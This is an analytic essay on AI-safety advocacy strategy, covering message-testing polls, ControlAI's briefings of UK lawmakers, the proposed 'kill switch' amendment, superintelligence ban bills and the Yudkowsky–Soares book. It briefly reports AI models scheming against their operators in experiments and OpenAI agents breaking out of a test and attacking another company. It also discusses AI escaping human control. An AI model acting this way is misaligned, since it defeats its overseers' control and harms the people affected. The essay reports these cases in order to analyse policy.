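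Removing the names stopped people from simply backing their own side. But the quotations differ in subject, length and tone, so the ranking doesn't show what people liked about each one. The Pope's is also hard to object to, because few people oppose moral discernment. Andreessen's drew 31% disagreement, and Toscano and Stone call it plausibly a "net disagree" statement, which is doubtful because slightly more people agreed with it than disagreed. None of the five quotations mentioned extinction, so the test doesn't show how a warning about it would have done.

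In another part of the survey, Toscano and Stone asked which harms should bring an AI company major fines or penalties. Support was 70% if its system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 43% if it gave a student wrong study help. People weren't choosing between the harms, so these results don't contradict the Seismic ranking. They suggest that voters who find an everyday harm more compelling may be just as willing to punish a severe one.

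The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found something similar in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its June poll of 1,007 likely voters. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The standards explicitly covered AI that creates bioweapons or evades human control. Naming those dangers evidently didn't put many people off, but the poll didn't test a version of the question without them, so it doesn't show whether naming them helped.

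Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, has tested many more messages. Its *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that, in experiments on over 1,000 videos, populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The paper's example script claims that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises a guaranteed job, healthcare and housing at the expense of corporations and billionaires. Unlike a MaxDiff test, these experiments measured an effect, but it was on support for a party. The script could win over voters without making them want any safety rule for AI.

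The firm asked people to choose between helping workers, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and giving companies incentives to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Respondents favoured helping workers by 58% to 20%. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, calls such choices false dichotomies. I think that's right about this question, since a government could fund both retraining and research, though the criticism doesn't undermine the video experiments.

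The British study *UK Compass* suggests that a message's structure matters as well as its subject. The research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed UK adults in December 2025 and ran dial tests of five policy messages. The messages that did best named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Those that offered hope without a named actor or a plan scored well at first, but their scores fell sharply when people thought them over. An extinction warning can easily leave out who is responsible and what the remedy is, so its poor results in other tests might come partly from how campaigners write it.

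### The case for starting with everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to keep extinction in mind. They argue that parents, workers and others with separate complaints can together create "policy demand", and that politicians who respond may pass rules that apply more widely. A law prompted by chatbot suicides could require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could then apply the same powers and expertise to systems that might cause a catastrophe.

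Trippenbach and colleagues take environmental policy as their model, where campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into one lasting agenda. In the US, for example, Congress wrote the Clean Air Act of 1970 largely with smog in mind, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that it also covered greenhouse gases. But that ruling came 37 years after the act, and in 2022 the court narrowed the government's powers over power plants. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, parental controls or symbolic bans, which would calm the public without building much capacity.

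John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that this risk was his main concern but that advocates had to take "side roads" to reach it. Alex McCoy of the political group Humans First said that problems with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres all stem from a small set of investors and executives having too much power and no guardrails. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder new to the field, adds that an organised public may keep a rule in place once industry lobbies against it.

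Believing that AI is dangerous doesn't seem to be enough to make people prioritise it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 25% thought so but didn't treat AI as an important issue. Only about 2% of voters therefore expected extinction and treated AI as important, which is roughly one in 14 (7%) of those who expected extinction. Among all voters, 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Allowing for rounding, people who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than voters overall to make it a priority.

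### The case for saying what one fears

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement that takes up every complaint about AI will drop the most important one. Popular demands, such as a halt to data centres, aren't necessarily good policy. He also thinks that advocates' best assets are their expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could damage both. Trippenbach and colleagues cite him approvingly for opposing a movement focused narrowly on AI safety, but he also rejects the broad popular movement they want.

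A county that refuses a data centre because of its water use may only send it to the next county, where the company can train the same model. But campaigners might be able to redirect this opposition towards AI rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% of voters wanted a ban when the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules. Support for a ban fell to 38% when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards, including measures against extreme risks. This suggests many opponents would accept a data centre with such rules, at least when a survey offers that option.

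A separate objection is about trust, since parents may feel used if an organisation talks to them about chatbots and they later learn that it mainly fears extinction. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that advocates should state their real concern plainly, as something sensible to worry about. If they sound embarrassed by it, they give listeners a reason to doubt it.

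I find this persuasive against concealment, but less so against opening with a different issue. Sherman says openly that extinction is his main concern, so he isn't deceiving anyone who follows him to a meeting about data centres. Many advocates also sincerely care about both kinds of harm. None of these tests measured trust, but researchers could easily do so by showing everyone the same message about children and telling a random half that the group behind it was founded to prevent extinction. The Engagious focus groups heard scripts that avoided concealment by beginning with current harms and going on to catastrophic risks. In the first round, participants backed the proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

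### What legislators have passed

Recent laws give some support to both sides.

| Law | Main concern | Main requirements | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | Intimate images, including AI fakes | Platforms must remove them within 48 hours | No |
| SB 243 (California, 2025) | Companion chatbots and suicide | Suicide protocols, reminders for minors, a right to sue | No |
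| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Catastrophic risk | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Yes |
| AI Act (EU, 2024) | Safety and rights across many uses | Duties that rise with risk | Yes, for the most capable models |

The first two laws are close to what Leicht would predict. They deal with real harms, but a company could comply with both and still train a system it couldn't control. SB 243's right to sue is a form of liability, one of the general tools that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for, but it applies only to companion chatbots.

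SB 53 covers severe risks, including a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, had been working on catastrophic risk since at least SB 1047, a stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He introduced SB 53 months before Raine's death became news, so it didn't grow out of the chatbot cases. California passed a chatbot law and a catastrophic risk law in the same session, through largely separate efforts.

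Soares and a friend who helped write SB 1047 drew opposite lessons from its veto. The friend thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares, who had advised making the extinction threat more explicit, noted that legislators had removed most of the bill's force and it was still vetoed. He describes the final bill as more or less a requirement for annual safety reports, but it also required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. SB 53 fits part of each view because it is weaker than SB 1047 and passed, yet it names catastrophic risk plainly. British lawmakers have also signed a ControlAI statement that names extinction, so some politicians are willing to address the subject publicly, although signing a statement is a smaller commitment than voting for a binding law.

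Bills that address everyday harms can fail too. In October 2025, on the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. He said it could end up banning minors from using such tools altogether. In both cases, he vetoed the more demanding bill, regardless of the harm it addressed.

The EU's AI Act is the best example of a law that expanded from ordinary harms to severe ones. The European Commission's 2021 proposal concentrated on uses such as hiring, credit and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators added duties for developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among them. Adding these duties was much easier because a broad law was already under negotiation. The push came mostly from officials, experts and specialist groups rather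 than from a public angry about hiring software. Transformer has since called the Act a fragile success, because the EU moved to dilute and delay it. The EU later postponed the duties for high-risk uses like hiring, so the parts of the law that covered everyday harms were no safer from delay.

Everyday concerns have probably helped most by blocking a federal override of state AI laws, which would have been bad for both camps. Toscano and Stone recount that Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to get an override through Congress and failed both times. In the first attempt, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure after Senator Marsha Blackburn turned against a compromise that she thought would leave children and artists exposed. That vote also left California free to pass SB 53 three months later. An experiment by Toscano and Stone's institute suggests that opposition to an override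 could last. It randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI, and voters in strongly Republican states said they would be less likely to support a Republican who wanted to override state laws. Toscano and Stone warn against taking such answers at face value, and their institute campaigns on the issue.

President Trump's response to those defeats shows how easily politicians can separate the two concerns. In December 2025 he ordered officials to draft a federal framework that would override many state AI laws, but told them not to propose overriding state protections for children. The order made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk.

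## Briefing lawmakers one at a time in the UK

ControlAI mentioned extinction in the first sentence of the text it asked British lawmakers to sign, while other campaigners tested ways to open with jobs or children. It approached lawmakers directly, without first building public pressure. In late 2024, the group had no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of the UK's legislatures had signed, and that September an MP introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence.

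### What the lawmakers signed

The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, a reference to the one-sentence statement of 2023. It distinguishes specialised AI, which helps growth and public services, from superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". It calls on the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

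This statement is easier to sign than it first looks. The opening sentence accurately reports what other people have said, so a lawmaker can accept it without expecting extinction. The promise comes from the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signed was supporting party policy, while an opposition member could use it to point out that Labour hadn't acted. The boldest claim, in the middle, is that superintelligence would endanger security. The signatories were asking for mandatory standards, and the text doesn't mention a pause or a ban.

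### From a cold email to a signature

lgonza and a co-author describe the campaign as a funnel that runs from a first approach to a briefing, a signature, a public statement and finally some action in Parliament.

García Martínez at first looked for lawmakers with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to people who had never heard of the group. She followed up repeatedly because she thought getting a reply depended on being near the top of an inbox at the right moment, and she reports that this made nobody angry with her. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask for the name of a colleague who might be interested.

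The briefing lasts about 45 minutes. She opens by handing over the 2023 statement with its list of signatories, and waits while the lawmaker finds names they know, such as Bill Gates. If she opened with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker would immediately ask how, and she doesn't think an adviser from a campaign group has the authority to convince them. Expert opinion did badly at raising people's estimates of the risk in the AI Impacts polls, but here it gives a politician a reason to keep listening and somebody to cite when a journalist asks why they signed.

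She then explains that developers train AI systems without writing out their behaviour, and describes experiments in which models schemed against the people running them. Some listeners assume that only a conscious or evil system could do that, so she tries to correct the idea early. She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public can use them. The comparison supports what the statement asks for but fits a prohibition less well, because a company whose drug passes its trials may sell it. ControlAI would reply that nobody could pass such a test for superintelligence today.

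Lawmakers are usually polite even when they aren't convinced, so García Martínez paid little attention to compliments and watched for actions, such as signing, introducing her to a colleague or offering to sponsor an event. The group then encourages signatories to speak publicly, such as in a newspaper article, and to use their powers to ask questions, call debates and propose changes to bills.

### How many signed, and how quickly

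ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza and the co-author, including a briefing for the prime minister's office. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, so they included about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons. Roughly three of ControlAI's nine to 15 employees did the work.

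About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting, up from one in three in May 2025. Applied to 160 meetings, that rate gives

$$0.485 \times 160 \approx 78$$

signatures, which leaves about 47 of the 125 who must have joined in some other way. Some signed by email and others before their meeting had begun. The figures are approximate, but it seems that more than a third of the signatories did not need a briefing of their own.

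Emails from constituents account for only a few of the signatures. ControlAI has a mailing list of over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the UK, and the British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to their representatives. The group estimates that these directly produced five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about one for every two meetings. But an email costs the group almost nothing, and a lawmaker who has received several may be more willing to accept a meeting, so the number of direct signatures probably understates the emails' value.

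*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) divides the campaign's growth into stages. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, because nobody wanted to be the first to take the risk. Growth was then steady until the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters. After that, supporters started introducing colleagues, and the message began spreading "faster and faster".

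The published totals support only part of this account. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians and a third had signed, which suggests about 25 supporters. The group passed 100 that December and reached 125 the following May, so it gained about 11 signatures a month in the second half of 2025 but only about five a month in early 2026. In July, the MP Alex Sobel still gave the total as "over 125" in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. The campaign may have run out of lawmakers who were easy to persuade, or its three staff may have been busy drafting legislation. García Martínez also credits events outside the group's control, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes, with making lawmakers more interested.

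### What the staff concluded

When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and MPs, they told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She admits she sometimes believed them. More than 100 lawmakers later signed, and she concluded that a campaign should require a lot of evidence before giving up a message it considers essential.

The prediction was plainly wrong. But the group never offered a random half of the lawmakers a version without the word "extinction", so it can't know whether the word reduced or increased the number of signatures. The result also doesn't contradict the message tests in which extinction ranked last with the public, because people in those tests were given a sentence or two, while the lawmakers had most of an hour with somebody who could answer their questions.

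Party mattered less than García Martínez had expected. A lawmaker's background was a better guide to how a meeting would go, such as whether they had studied computer science, worked on environmental problems or had a child in the technology industry. She advises against changing the message for different parties, because lawmakers compare notes and would soon notice.

One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "what can I do about it?" A lawmaker can understand the danger and still not know what to do about it, so she now brings up practical steps earlier in the meeting. Asking for a signature probably helped too, because it gave lawmakers with few staff and little time something they could do immediately.

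### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author call the campaign one of the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British political history. They compared it with eight others, chosen for their variety. The last column below divides each total by the number of months.

| Campaign | Cause | Supporters | Period | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | AI regulation | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
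| Big Ask | Binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge | EU referendum | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposing net zero policies | About 50 signatories | 3 years | 1.4 |
| Results UK | Global poverty | 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 0.8 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Environment | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |
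| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Palestine | 1,152 councillors | 2 months | 576 |
| Greenpeace | Climate | 223,737 voters | 12 months | 18,645 |

The last two rows are weak comparisons because councillors and voters are far more numerous than parliamentarians. Among the other campaigns, ControlAI comes second to the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth ran from 2005. If only MPs are counted, ControlAI also falls well behind the People's Pledge, with about three a month compared with seven. ControlAI's starting date is also uncertain. García Martínez writes that the group began asking for signatures in September 2024, which would make the period 20 months and reduce its overall rate to about six a month.

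The claim about resources is better supported, though it's not clear that ControlAI leads on that measure either. Each of its three parliamentary staff brought in about 2.6 signatures a month. Zero Hour had one or two people doing the same work, and if the average was one and a half, each brought in about 2.5 a month. The Big Ask had 10 to 20 people and a coalition of more than 100 organisations.

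ControlAI started with fewer advantages. YouGov had found 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge launched, and Boris Johnson signed the pledge within ten days. By 2005, most politicians already accepted that climate change was real. But before ControlAI began, lgonza and the co-author could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, the US congressman Ted Lieu.

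The two have ties to ControlAI and use the comparison to argue that donors should give it more money. They also chose the other campaigns and decided how to rate each one. For instance, they rate ControlAI's request as a high level of commitment, the same as Zero Hour's, although Zero Hour's supporters back a specific bill and ControlAI's back a general principle. But they picked well-known, fairly successful campaigns, which makes the comparison harder for ControlAI than a random selection would.

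The Big Ask is the most useful case for judging results. The government put a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it two years later. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that the People's Pledge also contributed to a constitutional change, which ControlAI has not done.

### Who accepted a meeting, and what a signature is worth

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, who posts as Andrea (2026), writes that the group began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. There are about 1,700, counting the devolved legislatures, so fewer than one in ten had taken part in a briefing by May 2026. The 48.5% figure covers only those who were interested enough to give up 45 minutes, and the rate would probably be lower among the others.

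Some supporters had also been working on AI for years. ControlAI's page on its UK campaign highlights Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired a Lords committee on AI in 2017 and 2018. Their support helps the group because colleagues trust them, but a briefing may have changed their views very little.

Signing carries little political risk for lawmakers because it doesn't commit them to a vote, and few voters care enough about AI to punish or reward them for it. One way to gauge supporters' commitment is to count how many later did something harder. When Sobel proposed an AI amendment in March 2026, 11 other MPs added their names. Even if all of them had signed ControlAI's statement, that would be about a quarter of the MPs who signed it. This is a respectable share for a campaign run by three people, but the number is far below the statement's 125 supporters.

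The group has also changed its request. García Martínez says its conversations with lawmakers started with regulation and moved on to a prohibition once they understood the problem. She reports that a growing number now speak in favour of a prohibition, but doesn't say how many. A lawmaker who wants safety tests for powerful models could have signed the statement in good faith and still oppose a ban, so the 125 can't be counted as supporters of the group's current policy. Sobel made this distinction in July, when he described the coalition as backing binding regulation and presented the ban as his own bill.

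### Debates and ministers' answers

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax opened a debate in the House of Lords by asking ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction". He feared there might be only about five years left to do it (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). Three weeks later the Lords debated an international moratorium. One speaker argued for dealing with superintelligence before it can be built, as a British committee had done with experiments on human embryos when it proposed a 14-day limit long before scientists could reach it (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026).

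lgonza and the co-author credit ControlAI with spearheading both debates. It certainly helped to bring them about, but it wasn't the only group at work. The MP who opened a debate in December thanked two people from PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, for their help in preparing it, as the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) shows.

Ministers were willing to discuss the subject but not to legislate. That same month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". In January, peers asked the government how it would regulate the technology. Lord Clement-Jones complained that, 18 months after the election, the government had published neither its promised consultation nor a draft law. The minister replied that existing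 regulators already covered most AI systems, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. Those regulators can deal with AI in medicine or banking, but none of them has the job of stopping a company from training a system it can't control. The AI Security Institute comes closest, but it evaluates companies' models only on a voluntary basis, as a guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI notes.

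The government's reply at the end of the moratorium debate was mostly about growth. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that the minister spoke of investing over £500 million in British AI start-ups and said the country's resilience depended on being competitive. A year of briefings had made superintelligence a normal subject for debate in the Lords, but the policy had not changed.

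### The kill switch amendment

On 18 March 2026 Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. The amendment, NC12, was drafted with ControlAI's help and became known as the "kill switch". It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm to human life, national security or critical infrastructure. The amendment's text in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) covers harm from AI systems that people are directing as well as from those acting on their own, so a criminal gang's attack using AI could have qualified.

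The minister would also have had to report on what might cause such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, NC12 could have introduced the first legal definition of superintelligence. The 11 MPs who backed NC12 came from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. They included John McDonnell, on the left of British politics, and Sir Desmond Swayne, on the right.

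MPs finished work on the bill in June without adding the power, and Sobel asked the Lords to take it up. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment there in September. By then the idea was more topical because OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company.

The government rejected the idea. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop others developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is true, but the amendment's supporters were proposing an emergency power over computers in Britain, which could be useful even if it did nothing about computers abroad. A better objection is that hospitals, banks and public services also rely on data centres, so shutting one down could cause some of the harm the power is meant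 to prevent. A workable law would need to specify which systems should stay on. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Mark Boost, who runs a British cloud company that would benefit from the change, said the country should also depend less on foreign technology firms.

### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, again drafted by ControlAI. He used the ten minute rule, which gives an MP ten minutes to make the case for a new law. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his speech between a ministerial statement on online safety and the government's health bill, when more MPs than usual are likely to be in the chamber. Bills introduced this way almost never become law without government support, because they get very little debating time. MLex's *UK proposed law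 to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often use them to raise awareness.

According to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill would forbid developing superintelligence in the UK and create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment. Officials would monitor work leading up to superintelligence and could restrict it. The government would also have to seek an international agreement to ban superintelligence everywhere.

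The bill's definition covers systems that could seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Because it doesn't refer to intelligence, it avoids the argument over whether a system has to beat humans at most tasks or all of them. But someone would still have to judge whether a system had that ability, preferably before it existed, and a company could always insist that its next model wouldn't have it. In practice, the bill would therefore rely mostly on its controls on earlier stages of development. Broad controls could affect a lot of ordinary AI research, while narrow ones might let a developer build such a system before anybody noticed.

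In his speech, Sobel treated superintelligence as a threat to sovereignty. He called it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU. He said the heads of AI companies put the chance of AI ending all human life at 10% to 25%. Some have given figures in that range, but others have declined to give any. He had opened his July article with the OpenAI attack and, like the ControlAI statement, cited the experts who warn of extinction.

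A commentator for UnHerd (2026) replied that humanity had survived famines, plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs, so even a superintelligent AI seemed unlikely to wipe it out. That record is some comfort about natural disasters, but it is less relevant to AI because none of those dangers could plan around people's attempts to stop them. Sceptics can still reasonably ask for evidence that an AI system could do so.

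Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government had told MLex a ban was not the "right approach", but that it was exploring narrower measures aimed at national security risks. The government's argument about the kill switch applies with more force to a national ban. Google DeepMind is based in London, but most of the leading companies are American or Chinese, and a British law would not stop them from building superintelligence at home. The bill's duty to seek a treaty is meant to address this. Sobel accepted in his article that the bill alone might not produce an international agreement, and suggested that Britain use its 2027 G20 presidency to push for one.

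Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that summer, had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. In September, Burnham acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security. ControlAI's supporters had been asking for that kind of attention, but LBC links his remark to a public warning from a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, and the OpenAI attack had also been in the news. It would be hard to separate the effect of the briefings from the effects of these events. The briefings may have mattered most by ensuring that some MPs and peers already understood the issue and had an amendment ready when the news broke.

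### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has begun using the same method abroad. In Canada, a single employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. The Canadian Parliament held a series of hearings on AI risk, where Miotti and others who want to prevent superintelligence testified, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. ControlAI has since started a Canadian campaign for a prohibition. Hearings put the arguments on the official record, but when the witnesses come largely from one side, the hearings are little evidence of whether the committee agreed.

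Progress in the US has been harder to measure. In a similar period, a team equivalent to slightly more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in over 90 offices. Congress has 535 voting members, and lgonza and the co-author report no American equivalent of the 125 signatures. Miotti counts more than 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people to British and American lawmakers by January 2026. British subscribers had sent a little over 10,000, so the great majority must have gone to Americans, but there appears to be no published estimate of what those messages achieved.

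On 23 September 2026, two weeks after Sobel's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. It goes further than the British bill because it would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. ControlAI had said it was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions support from employees of AI companies and not from the group. The newspaper considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control. Both of its sponsors are prominent progressives, whereas ControlAI's British signatories come from across the political spectrum.

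## The 2025 campaign against building superintelligence

ControlAI usually asked lawmakers for binding rules first and brought up a ban once they understood the problem. In the autumn of 2025, two other groups asked the public to support a ban from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September, and the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence in October. The book's case for a ban rests on a prediction of extinction, but people could sign the statement without accepting that prediction.

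### The book's claim, and why the writers didn't soften it

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They want an international treaty to stop anyone from building one. Their proposal would make it illegal to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. As a last resort, governments would bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

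Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food, because ripe fruit gave them energy. People later invented sweeteners that satisfy this taste without providing energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to go wrong in a similar way. An AI system would acquire wants that fitted its developers' aims during training, but once it was powerful enough, it would satisfy those wants in ways nobody intended.

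In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urged people to say what they believe "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. He suspects that many advocates are so uncomfortable departing from the consensus that they assume their audience would react badly, and so never find out. ControlAI's experience fits this, since staffers had told the group that no lawmaker would sign a text containing the word "extinction". Blunt warnings also match what advocates are asking for, because a government that thinks AI poses "serious challenges" has no reason to restrict the ownership of nine chips, let alone threaten an air strike.

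But people who say "might" aren't necessarily timid. An advocate who puts the chance of extinction at 25% would misreport their view by repeating the book's title. Soares also overstated his case in the discussion of his essay, where he doubted that more than a few people who had studied the subject thought the chance of danger was really small. Readers objected that they knew of informed sceptics who put it at around 1%, and one pointed out that his argument didn't depend on the claim.

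The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. The list ranks books against others sold in the same week, so it doesn't measure how many people read the book or agreed with it. The book's sales also don't rule out that warnings of death make people look away, because the buyers may have been people the title didn't bother. Reviewers disagreed sharply. David Shariatmadari, in the *Guardian*, found the book clear and its conclusions hard to accept, while Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual.

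### Whether certainty costs credibility

Some of the book's critics share its concern about AI. The philosopher William MacAskill, who has long argued for taking extinction risk from AI seriously, found the book disappointing. He thought it moved too quickly from claiming that developers would align AI imperfectly to claiming that the result would be catastrophic. Other readers asked how anyone could be so confident about something that has never happened. In an interview about the book on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares was asked whether its scenario was a realistic prediction or a worst-case thought experiment.

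Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a person can be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. An amateur who plays a top chess program can't predict its moves, but can predict that it will win. This shows that such confidence is possible, but not that it is justified for superintelligence. The amateur can rely on a long record of chess programs beating amateurs, and there is no such record of a superintelligence competing with humanity.

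Supporting a ban also requires believing much less than the title claims. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably want to stop superintelligence. By claiming near-certainty, Yudkowsky and Soares let critics refute the title by finding one plausible way to survive, even though the case for a ban may still stand. But the leaders of the biggest AI companies had endorsed the cautious one-sentence warning of 2023 and kept building, so it was reasonable to try a message that would be harder to endorse and then ignore.

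### The survey at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares presented the book's argument at a public event at Harvard University. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then had a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Soares also took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

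Kestin and Soares asked people for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

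The change depended on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| All matched | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

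The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about it. These groups are small. Nine people each moving up one 20-point range would produce the 12-point gain in the first row, and the fall among experts comes from two people.

People's average confidence in their estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. It rose most, by 0.80, among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Agreement had little room to rise and went from 93% to 96%, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

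This audience was unusual. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same sentence, compared with 93% here. People who chose to spend an evening on a book with this title were presumably willing to hear its argument, so the changes in their views are weak evidence of how other people would react.

The study also had no control group, so the argument itself may not explain all of the change even among the people in the room. After an hour in a sympathetic crowd, some may have felt that they ought to give a higher number, a pressure that an anonymous survey would reduce but not remove. Another 40 people answered beforehand but had no matched answer afterwards. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would have been

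$$6.4 \times \frac{89}{129} \approx 4.4$$

percentage points. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when a persuasive talk could have made people feel that they had known less beforehand.

Whatever caused the changes, the survey doesn't test whether it helped to state the claim without softening it. To test that, Soares would have to split an audience at random and give each half a different version of the talk, one saying that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other that it might.

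### The Statement on Superintelligence

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement on 22 October. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until two conditions are met. There must be a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must give the project "strong" support.

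Both conditions have to hold, so even a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would stay illegal if the public didn't want it. The statement therefore suits people who object to machines replacing human work or judgement, as well as people worried about safety. The preamble on the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* page reflects this by listing economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control before national security, and extinction last.

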